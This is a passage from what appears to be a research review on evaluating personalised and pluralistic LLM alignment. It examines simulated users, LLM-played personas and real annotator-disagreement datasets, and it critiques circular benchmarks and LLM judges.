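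In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues dropped the weights and treated each reward model as a user. They used eight public reward models to label UltraFeedback, and PersonalLLM's ten reward models to label the first two answers to each PersonalLLM prompt. The reward models agreed so often that Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three models differed from the majority. Like the filters in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, this raises the largest possible gain, because a pooled model can match at most seven of the ten labels, or five of the eight, on each remaining pair.

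### Do the benchmarks assume what the methods assume?

The scores of all PersonalLLM users can be written as a table with a row for each user and a column for each answer. Each row is a weighted sum of the same ten rows, one for each reward model, so the table has a rank of at most ten however many users there are. LoRe assumes a table of this form, with user weights that are non-negative and sum to one, as they are in PersonalLLM. Xu and colleagues' own method makes the same assumption, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model also use weighted sums, but without these limits on the weights.

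This makes comparing methods on PersonalLLM partly circular, because a method that assumes a few shared scorers has the right description of the users before it sees any data. The advantage is greatest for unseen users. At α = 0.001, nearly every user follows one of ten reward models, so a method that has learned all ten needs only four well-chosen labels to identify which one a new user follows, and Bose and colleagues provided nine.

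Real people with ordinary preferences could break this pattern. Someone might want short recipes but long explanations of code, while their neighbour wants the opposite. A PersonalLLM user's weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't represent either person unless one of the scorers happens to rate responses that way. If people's preferences could match a different one of the ten scorers on each of 20 topics, a weighted sum might need as many as 200 scorers to represent them all, and it would then need many more labels from each person.

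The benchmark and the method don't match perfectly, though. LoRe has to learn its scorers from text features produced by another reward model, and those features may not contain everything that affects the ten reward models' scores. Xu and colleagues used only two shared scorers for PersonalLLM, although ten had generated the labels. For HelpSteer2 they used five, the true number. LoRe also outperformed the other methods on two datasets with real users, so its lead on PersonalLLM can't be due entirely to the simulation.

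Barreto and colleagues tested the assumption more fairly by using reward models as users. They trained on all but one of the reward models, then adapted to the held-out one using 50 of its labels. This design does not require the held-out reward model to be a weighted sum of the others. The reward-feature model still matched or clearly beat a pooled model in most cases, which suggests that shared features can help with a user from outside the training population.

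Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model averages out the differences among its many annotators. They may be right, but people are also less consistent than reward models, which would reduce the advantage.

### What a known truth makes possible

The main argument for simulation is that the researcher knows each user's true scoring rule and can check directly whether a method has found it. Datasets of human labels don't include each person's true rule, so they don't allow this check.

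Chen and colleagues did check this for PAL, their method that places each user between shared prototypes. They drew the answers and two to four prototypes as random points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, keeping the prototypes a minimum distance apart. Each user's ideal point was either one of the prototypes or a weighted average of them. The user preferred whichever answer was closer to that point after a fixed linear transformation, which PAL had to learn.

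PAL was about 7 percentage points more accurate with several prototypes than with one. With enough labels per user, Chen and colleagues could also infer the true number of prototypes from its accuracy, but extra prototypes made the predictions worse when there were too few labels. In a two-dimensional version, they plotted the estimated ideal points next to the true ones, and the two sets lined up.

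This simulation is as circular as PersonalLLM. Because the transformation is linear, a user's gap between two squared distances is the weighted average of the prototypes' gaps:

gap for user u = w_u1 × (gap for prototype 1) + … + w_uK × (gap for prototype K)

That does no harm when the purpose is to find out whether the training procedure works and how many labels it needs. It also makes a negative result on human data more informative. Extra prototypes barely changed PAL's accuracy on the real choices of the Reddit TL;DR workers. If PAL had failed in the simulation too, we could infer almost nothing about the workers from this. Since it succeeded, there is some reason to think that they did not fall into clear groups, although the text features may have missed what they disagreed about, or some workers may have been far from all the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't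 represent anyone outside the region that the prototypes span, and their simulation contains no such user.

Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a reward model's error on new users can differ from its error in training. For m raters with n labels each, the bound depends on

(1/m) × (variation within raters / n + variation between raters)

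More labels from the same raters reduce only the first term in the brackets, so for a fixed number of labels, error across the population is lowest when the labels come from as many people as possible. Learning one person's tastes still takes several labels from that person. To test the prediction, Barreto and colleagues varied the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100 and tested on 500 new users each time. Accuracy rose with the number of raters, as predicted. Recruiting a new human population for every setting would have been far more expensive, and experimenters can't set how much real people disagree.

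Knowing the simulated users' true preferences also helps researchers detect gains that don't come from learning those preferences. Xu and colleagues randomly reversed a growing share of the HelpSteer2 users' labels. Their method's lead over its strongest rival was largest, at 6.7 points, when they reversed half of the labels. Labels reversed at that rate carry no information about any user's preferences, so this lead can't come from learning what users want.

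A simulated user can judge an answer that did not exist when the data was collected. Bose and colleagues point out that the people who gave recorded labels can no longer be asked. Zollo and colleagues used simulated users to score new answers from a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, after showing it a few answers that each user liked. The scores rose, but they also rose in a control that presented each user's least-liked answers as favourites. All eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than the chatbot, so part of the improvement came from imitating better writing rather than from personalisation.

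Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users are realistic. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in computer vision. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart isn't a realistic task either, yet methods that improved on ImageNet also improved in real applications. But ImageNet's photographs show real dogs, while nobody is known to have the preferences of a PersonalLLM user. The comparison holds only if the methods that do best on simulated users also do best on people, which can't be tested with more simulation.

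## Disagreement made by language models playing different people

A language model can also play the user. A researcher describes a person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio who distrusts large companies, and asks the model to judge answers as that person would. A user described this way is easier to understand than one defined by a list of weights on ten reward models, and can judge text on any subject.

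Researchers usually write or generate many profiles and prompt a language model with each one to choose between pairs of answers. They often have a model write the answers for each profile too. They then train a personalised model on the resulting labels, and either test it on held-out labels or have a language model judge its answers. The profiles can describe invented people or real ones, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), where GPT-4o stands in for participants in PRISM. In both cases the disagreement comes from what the language model associates with the profiles.

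### Six preferences written as instructions

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used profiles made of three instructions. Each user wants answers that are either simple enough for a schoolchild or understandable only to a PhD student in the field, either concise or full of background, and either friendly and funny or unfriendly. These choices give eight possible users.

The language model Tulu-30B generated the training data by answering each of 10,000 prompts twice while following one of the six instructions. GPT-4 was given the same instruction and picked the answer that fitted it better. Reward models trained on these pairs alone were not robust enough, so Jang and colleagues added a "neutral" and a "negative" answer to each prompt. The reward model then learned from four comparisons: GPT-4's choice between the two original answers, an original over the neutral one,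 an original over the negative one, and the neutral one over the negative one. GPT-4 judged only the first comparison, and the researchers fixed the other three labels in advance, according to how Tulu had generated each answer.

The chatbot also receives the user's three instructions, so it doesn't have to infer anyone's tastes from labels. Jang and colleagues compared two main ways of training it. Prompted MORL trains one chatbot on all eight combinations of instructions. Personalized Soups trains a separate chatbot for each of the six instructions and averages the parameters of the three that match the user's instructions, so a new preference requires training only one more chatbot.

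The test used 50 prompts for each of the eight users. A judge compared two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences, and the method that won on more of them won the comparison. GPT-4 judged first, followed by 24 crowdworkers, who applied the simulated users' preferences and not their own. These are the average win rates against the other five methods, leaving out ties:

| Method | GPT-4 judging | Crowdworkers judging |
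|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 picked | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Starting model, given the instructions | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Starting model, no instructions | 44.0% | 42.4% |

The best method depends on the judge. The starting model with instructions beat ordinary RLHF in 62% of decided comparisons according to GPT-4, but in 47% according to the crowdworkers. With 50 prompts, chance could explain some of these differences. Still, the two sets of results should have been close, because GPT-4 also produced the training labels and the crowdworkers were applying the same written preferences.

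### Profiles drawn from the census

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) described their users in much more detail. They started from census records of individual Americans, which preserve realistic combinations of attributes. They then added a personality profile, along with values and quirks from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle, and removed about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The final population has 1,586 personas.

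The personas judge answers to 3,868 PRISM questions that GPT-4 classified as controversial. Castricato and colleagues matched questions to personas at random. In PRISM, people's backgrounds are related to the topics they discuss, so a model could learn to guess the user from the topic.

GPT-4 first answers a question without seeing a persona, then rewrites the answer to reflect a given persona's values. The rewritten answer is labeled as the one the persona prefers. Each persona has 200 pairs of answers, for a total of 317,200. As a check, Castricato and colleagues had a language model play the personas and choose between the two answers, and it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

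Because the rewritten answer always wins under this rule, a pooled reward model could match every label without any information about the persona. It would only have to tell rewritten answers from first drafts, perhaps by their firmer positions. A better test would have each persona choose between answers rewritten for two different personas.

*PERSONA* also includes a test for chatbots, in which a language model given the profile judges whether a chatbot's answer needs revision to be properly personalised. Chatbots without the profile passed only about 5% of the time. The test measures personalisation, not satisfaction, so this result doesn't show that real people would be unhappy with 95% of ordinary answers.

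To validate the personas, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people and asked each to imitate one persona on ten questions. Agreement between these people and GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If both answers were equally popular, that would mean 80–90% raw agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-4 interprets a written character much as people do, but not that a person who fits the profile would make the same choices, because the participants weren't giving their own preferences.

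Two later studies suggest that language models are much better at applying a stated preference than at working out an unstated one. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a Qwen model and human raters favoured the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs when both applied a written rubric of what a user wanted. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) instead asked four language models to predict whether real users had liked personalised research reports, and none did better than always guessing the more common outcome.

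### One model as labeller and judge

Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 both to produce the data and to evaluate chatbots, so that the test would measure the preferences in the training data. This makes the benchmark easy to reproduce, but any mistake GPT-4 makes about a persona appears in both the training labels and the test, so the benchmark can't detect it.

For example, suppose that GPT-4 playing a certain person makes the same choice as that person on 65% of pairs, and that a personalised model learns to match GPT-4 on 95%. The benchmark reports 95% accuracy. If the two kinds of error are independent, the personalised model matches the real person on

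0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 63.5%

of pairs. If GPT-4 were right about the person on 90% of pairs, the true figure would be 86%, but the benchmark would still report 95%.

A judge may also reward things that have nothing to do with the user. *APM* (2026) tested this by telling a chatbot to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave these answers higher scores for personalisation. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to sound as if it knows its users without learning anything about them.

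Using a second model as judge helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate comments by real users, with GPT-5 mini scoring the outputs during training and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring them in testing. Because the target comments were real, a misconception about the users that both judges shared would also be easier to detect.

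### Accurate predictions from nearly identical users

Even if a language model understands each profile reasonably well, its simulated users may be too similar to one another. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (ICML 2026) tested this with about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. It used a Bradley–Terry model to place each reviewer in a space where nearby points represent similar preferences. It then had two open-weight language models rate a sample of products as different personas, and placed those personas in the same space. Some personas were based on a real reviewer's history, and others were invented freely.

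The personas based on real histories were about 30 times closer to the real distribution on one measure, and ranked products correctly 72–85% of the time. But they covered only 4.6–9.4% of the real population's preferences. Personas within a group were also more alike than matched real users, with similarities of 0.94–0.99 compared with 0.56–0.68, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction.

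*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of coverage as the share of real people who have at least one simulated person at least as close to them as their k-th nearest human neighbour, for some small number k. So more than 90% of the Amazon reviewers had no persona as close to them as their k-th nearest fellow reviewer. Generating too few personas would also lower coverage, but it wouldn't make the personas so similar to one another.

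A simulator can predict preferences accurately without simulating any diversity, because people agree about many products. Suppose users' scores for product A minus their scores for product B follow a bell curve with mean 0.84 and standard deviation 1. About 80% of users then prefer A. A simulator that gives every user the average difference of 0.84 is right for about 80% of users, even though its simulated users are all identical. It has learned only that A is more popular, so it can't identify the users who prefer B.

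Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this effect in survey answers by splitting each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from it

In one of four datasets, GPT-4.1 played 1,728 people using detailed records of their earlier survey answers. Its average answers to the questions correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. Its predictions of how individuals deviated from the average explained only 4.4% of the variation between people, and this share ranged from 1.8% to 10.8% in the other datasets. In all four datasets, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model.

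Most of the failure isn't due to people answering inconsistently. In one dataset, the same people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, but the language model explained only 5.3%. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers, so a profile can't help much unless it contains something relevant to the question.

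Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made the simulated population more realistic but the simulated individuals less so. The typical spread of answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model captured less of people's stable, question-specific deviations, down from 4.3% of the variation to 1.7%. A test of personalisation therefore needs more than the right amount of disagreement. If the simulator assigns opinions to the wrong people, a personalised model can learn to predict the simulated answers perfectly and still be wrong about the real people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly reports that adding information about each person improved the overall distribution of answers more consistently than it improved exact matches.

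### More personas and richer profiles

Generating more personas doesn't seem to help much. Xiao and colleagues had eight language models answer a standard personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. Coverage ranged from 6% to 80% across the models, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised it little.

The models that followed their assigned personalities most closely also exaggerated them. In every model where the correlation between assigned and expressed traits was above 0.9, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Psychologists consider a difference of two standard deviations huge. The comparison is a little unfair because personas told to be high or low on a trait are extreme by design, but six is still far outside the normal range.

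Changing how the personas are written may widen the range. *Persona Generators* (2026) optimised the persona generator for diversity, and the resulting personas varied more than baseline personas in how they told jokes or dealt with a car crash. This helps with coverage, but a more varied set of personas could still assign preferences to the wrong kinds of people.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether simulated disagreement occurs between the same groups as real disagreement. They defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education and religion, and found pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in human data. They then had language models play members of each group. If the simulation worked, the pairs that disagreed most in reality would also disagree most in the simulation, and the correlation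 between real and simulated disagreement would be near 1.

The correlations ranged from −0.37, when GPT-4o rated the appearance of websites, to 0.30, when Qwen3-8B-Base answered the political and social questions in OpinionQA. On moral dilemmas, they ranged from −0.30 for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 90 billion parameters to 0.09 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected only pairs with large disagreements, which tends to weaken a correlation. Some of their groups may also have been small enough for chance to affect the human results. Both problems would push the correlations towards zero, but they don't explain why so many were negative.

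Adding attributes to the profiles also made the models' internal representations of the personas more alike. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between the representations of two personas fell from 14.4 with only age and gender to 5.9 with education, decision style and background added. Describing the same attributes at greater length did not have this effect. These distances don't translate directly into different choices, so they are weaker evidence than the correlations.

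### Training on synthetic and real responses

Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe how synthetic users can make a training method look better than it is. Before developing HumanLM, they spent a month trying to train a user simulator on synthetic Reddit comments. They compared training on 10,000 comments by GPT-4o mini with training on about 10,000 by real users. Both runs used the same algorithm, computing power and reward. The reward measured how close the simulator's comment was in meaning to the target comment.

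The reward rose steadily on the synthetic comments but barely moved on the real ones. To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how probable each comment was according to Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either set. GPT-4o mini's comments were about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own. The real comments were less predictable and much more varied. For instance, many people mocked the original post, while the synthetic comments mostly agreed or disagreed with it for similar reasons. The similarity between the two models is also a reason to doubt that changing the judge fully solves the problem of shared mistakes.

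Simulators may still be able to learn from real people, even though the reward stayed flat on real data. A person would not write the same comment twice, so some difference between simulated and real comments is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues later made progress on real comments by rewarding the simulator for matching a user's stance, emotions and other underlying states as well as the response itself. Their average score was 16% higher than the best alternative's, but it was still only 13, compared with about 10 for the untrained model.

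Training on simulated labels can also fail to transfer to human labels. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), models trained on labels from language-model personas were less accurate when tested on labels from human annotators, probably because the personas did not correspond to the individual people who labelled the data.

### A person's own judgements in place of a profile

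A language model can simulate a particular person using that person's past judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements of pairs of answers from 32 trained annotators, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Annotators could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". They later watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud. A language model then predicted how an annotator had judged 60 other pairs, given between one and eight of that annotator's judgements and sometimes the explanations.

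The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all now well behind the best available. Averaged over every set-up, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight judgements and their explanations, gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. He and colleagues chose this set-up from 64 after seeing the results, so those gains are probably somewhat too high.

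Part of the improvement depended on the examples coming from the same annotator. With examples from a different annotator, average accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. The models also correctly predicted about 36% of the labels on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. Always predicting the majority label would get none of these right, but guessing randomly among three labels would get 33%.

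The method did not reliably beat the much simpler approach of always predicting each person's most common label. That label was often "neutral", which annotators chose for 44% of the harmlessness pairs and 31% of the helpfulness pairs. The people who chose it most often on helpfulness were the hardest to simulate. The personas in *PERSONA* are never neutral, because the labelling rule always assigns them a preferred response.

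## What annotators disagree about in real preference data

Disagreement between people is harder to interpret than disagreement between simulated users, because nobody designed it. Two labels may differ because of taste, morals, a misread prompt or a misclick. Real disagreement is also harder to observe, because most preference datasets were not designed to record it. Researchers who want it mostly use six datasets, which differ mainly in how many people judged the same pair of answers and how many pairs each person judged.

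### Who labelled what

Reddit TL;DR is the oldest of the six. Each comparison of summaries includes a worker identifier, but most comparisons have only one labeller. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires data on how opinion divides on each pair, so it uses only the small subset with at least two labellers.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and don't know which models they are judging. The public sample has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 per user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) looked for users whose votes could support a test of personalisation. They required at least five preference pairs per user, had GPT-4o mini pick out prompts that left room for personal taste, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed.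 This left 131 users, with a median of seven pairs each.

PRISM's 1,500 participants also wrote their own prompts and were encouraged to discuss values and controversial subjects. Several models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In later turns, all the answers came from the model the participant had preferred in the first. Ratings produce more pairs than simple choices do, since four rated answers can form six pairs. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs with ratings less than 10% apart, where a preference would be doubtful.

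In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, by contrast, hired annotators judge answers to prompts that other people wrote. Two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 answer pairs. Each annotator chose the better answer overall or called a tie, and said whether any preference was clear or slight. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 189 annotators with an average of 225 labels each. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports 227 annotators, which would make the average about 184.

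In HelpSteer2, three to five people from a pool of about 1,000 US crowdworkers scored each answer separately on a five-point scale. The difference between a person's scores for two answers serves as that person's preference. The first release hid disagreements because it contained only mean scores, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, and left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

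Community Alignment, from researchers at Meta, is the largest of the six. Its 3,603 annotators live in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose the best of four answers, first for prompts they were given and then for prompts they wrote themselves. The researchers told them to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, one of which offered one relevant answer and three irrelevant ones.

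| Dataset | People | Size | Judgements per person | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public sample | 13,383 | 33,000 votes | 2.5 on average | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | Median 19 | 1 |
| MultiPref | 189 or 227 | 10,461 pairs | 225 or 184 on average | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | About 12,000 pairs | 75 on average | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | Median 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

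Community Alignment annotators choose one answer out of four, which produces three preference pairs per choice and about 200 pairs for a typical annotator. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses 200 of the dataset's English-speaking annotators with at least 50 pairs each, and the median among them is 225 pairs. Its PRISM test has a median of only 15 pairs per person. If a method finds no personal differences in PRISM, the participants may be alike, or they may have given too few labels to tell.

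### Why several people must judge the same pair

When two people label different prompts, as with the groups that labelled only cooking or only coding, we can't be sure whether their tastes differ or only the prompts do. A model can estimate this by comparing their choices on similar prompts, but the result depends on how the model measures similarity. If two people judge the same pair of responses and choose differently, they disagree, at least on that occasion.

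The amount of visible disagreement also depends on how many people judge each pair. If a share p of the population prefers answer A, the chance that n randomly chosen people don't all make the same choice is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a pair splits the population 90/10, the chance that randomly chosen annotators will not all agree is 18% with two annotators, 34% with four and 65% with ten. A dataset with more annotators per pair will therefore contain more disputed pairs, even if the population and the answers are the same.

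MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had several people judge the same prompt before Community Alignment did, although *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment as the first preference dataset to do so. Unlike Community Alignment, neither has ten people per item. Ten people are enough to reveal most minority views but not to estimate their share precisely. When opinion is evenly split, the share estimated from ten votes has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

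Having several annotators label the same prompts leaves fewer labels for other prompts, and it doesn't replace collecting many labels from each person. It also doesn't show whether a person would make the same choice if asked again later.

### Ten causes of diverging labels

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed study of what annotators disagree about. They called a pair of answers, A and B, "diverging" if at least one annotator preferred A, at least one preferred B, and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. In MultiPref, for example, a pair qualifies if one person clearly prefers A, one slightly prefers B and two call it a tie. It does not qualify if two people slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, or if one clearly prefers A and the others call it a tie. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer instead of comparing the two, so Zhang and colleagues treated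 a one-point difference between an annotator's scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a clear one.

By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Strong disagreement, where at least one annotator clearly prefers one answer and at least one clearly prefers the other, is more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%). Overall agreement is low in both datasets. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

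Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers categorised another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories in the same way. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | What divides the two answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
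| Unclear prompt | Each answer fits a different valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Quality of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
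| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word list of considerations, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. Unclear prompts cause a different kind of disagreement. When asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model introduced itself as robust and scalable, while another displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

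With samples this small, a figure of 20% could easily be off by 5 points or more. The three researchers also often disagreed about the causes (kappa just under 0.6). Still, the causes are broadly similar in both datasets, and style is a far more common cause than any moral question.

### How much of this is value disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* similarly infers that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements should count as pure annotation error. But the "errors" in the taxonomy are errors in the answers, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button.

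The method could not have identified such cases anyway. A researcher who sees a 356-word answer beside a 53-word one will reasonably attribute the disagreement to length, but the answers would look the same if the annotators had chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues categorised only diverging pairs. Checking pairs where everyone agreed would have helped, because if length differed just as much in those, it would be a weak explanation of why people disagree.

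Value disagreement also has to be stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range of labels, from those that express a stable preference, through those that express a weak preference dependent on context, to those given by people with no preference at all. A lasting preference for short answers would count as value disagreement, and a personalised model could learn it, but a reaction to one long answer at the end of a tiring session would not count.

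The hired annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 judged answers to other people's questions, which further complicates their disagreements. For example, one MultiPref prompt comes from someone who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants it explained. Two annotators who would want the same explanation for themselves might still disagree about how much physics the person asking knows. Annotators may also disagree about what an unclear prompt means, which the person who wrote it could usually clear up at once. In such cases, asking a clarifying question would often be more useful than personalisation.

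Disagreement about what is right, rather than what is pleasant to read, should mostly show up in the four categories that involve refusals. Together, these categories cover at most 45% of diverging pairs in the MultiPref sample and 8% in the HelpSteer2 sample, and less if some pairs have more than one of these causes. Multiplying by the share of pairs that diverge gives upper limits of about 18% of all MultiPref pairs and 2% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The datasets probably differ because of their prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests, which may account for much of its disagreement about refusals.

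Most of the disagreement in these two datasets concerns how an answer is written or what the question meant. Some of it may be stable enough to personalise for. However, these disagreements offer little evidence about the conflicts between cultures or political outlooks that often motivate pluralistic methods.

### Disagreement that models do not notice

In theory, an unrestricted pooled model gives nearly equal scores to two answers that divide people. To test this on new pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and checked whether small score gaps identified the pairs with strong disagreement.

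When a strongly disputed pair was compared with another pair, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave the disputed pair the smaller score gap only 46% of the time in MultiPref and 48% in HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. That model was trained on majority votes, but training on every individual label did not help.

Zhang and colleagues then trained their own version of distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores. It identified disputed pairs 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy in predicting individual labels. A model that predicted how many people would give each HelpSteer2 score did best, at 65%. These figures are modest, perhaps because the language model was too small to recognise a divisive answer, or because much of the disagreement does not depend on anything in the text.

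Language models used as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge using the standard prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark derived from Chatbot Arena, declared a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed. When annotators were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A benchmark scored by such a judge can therefore lose real disagreement that annotators recorded.

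### Individual rankings in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users vote on different prompts but the same models, so their rankings of the models can be compared. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) selected the 115 of 13,383 sampled users who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked 20 models for each user in two ways, then correlated each ranking with the one based on all users' votes.

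The first method was Elo, a rating system from chess in which every model starts with the same rating and gains or loses points after each vote. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43, and individual correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. The second method fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each user's votes. The average correlation fell to 0.04, and 66 of the 115 users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most users.

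That conclusion needs a comparison with what chance alone would produce. The average user in the study wrote 59 prompts. Each vote compares two of the 20 models, so the average user saw each model about six times, and a user with 25 votes saw each only two or three times.

Suppose that all users had identical preferences, and that the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A win rate measured over six votes has a sampling error of about 20 points, so its correlation with the true win rate would be

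15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes, the sampling error is about 32 points and the correlation is 0.43. The average Elo result is therefore close to what users with identical tastes might produce. The low correlation is not good evidence that Arena users disagree, though it doesn't show that they agree either.

The Bradley–Terry result is lower than this calculation would predict, but both results come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the overall one. In their procedure, though, each user's ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so the overall ranking cannot influence them. More likely, Bradley–Terry estimates become unstable with so few votes. A model that won the only comparison it appeared in gets an infinite score and goes to the top of that user's list.

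Some of the real differences between rankings may also come from the questions people asked. One user wrote mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. If one model is better at history and another at programming, two people with the same taste in answers can rank them differently because they ask about different subjects. Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict that user's ratings, reducing the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. But they measured this on just 18 users, and they had used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's design.

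### Disagreement that the answers never bring out

The evidence so far suggests that recorded disagreement may exaggerate how much people's values differ, but it can also understate the difference if the answers on offer are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply. If every answer is secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as length, and their labels will not show this difference.

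To find out whether this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first contrasts traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, with secular-rational ones. The second contrasts survival values, which stress economic and physical security, with self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance of minorities.

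The survey had 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and each participant saw 20. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers, one of which was the ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three, which the researchers selected to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. A person's score on each of these dimensions is the average of their choices, counting a secular-rational or self-expression answer as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5 and a traditional or survival answer as 0.

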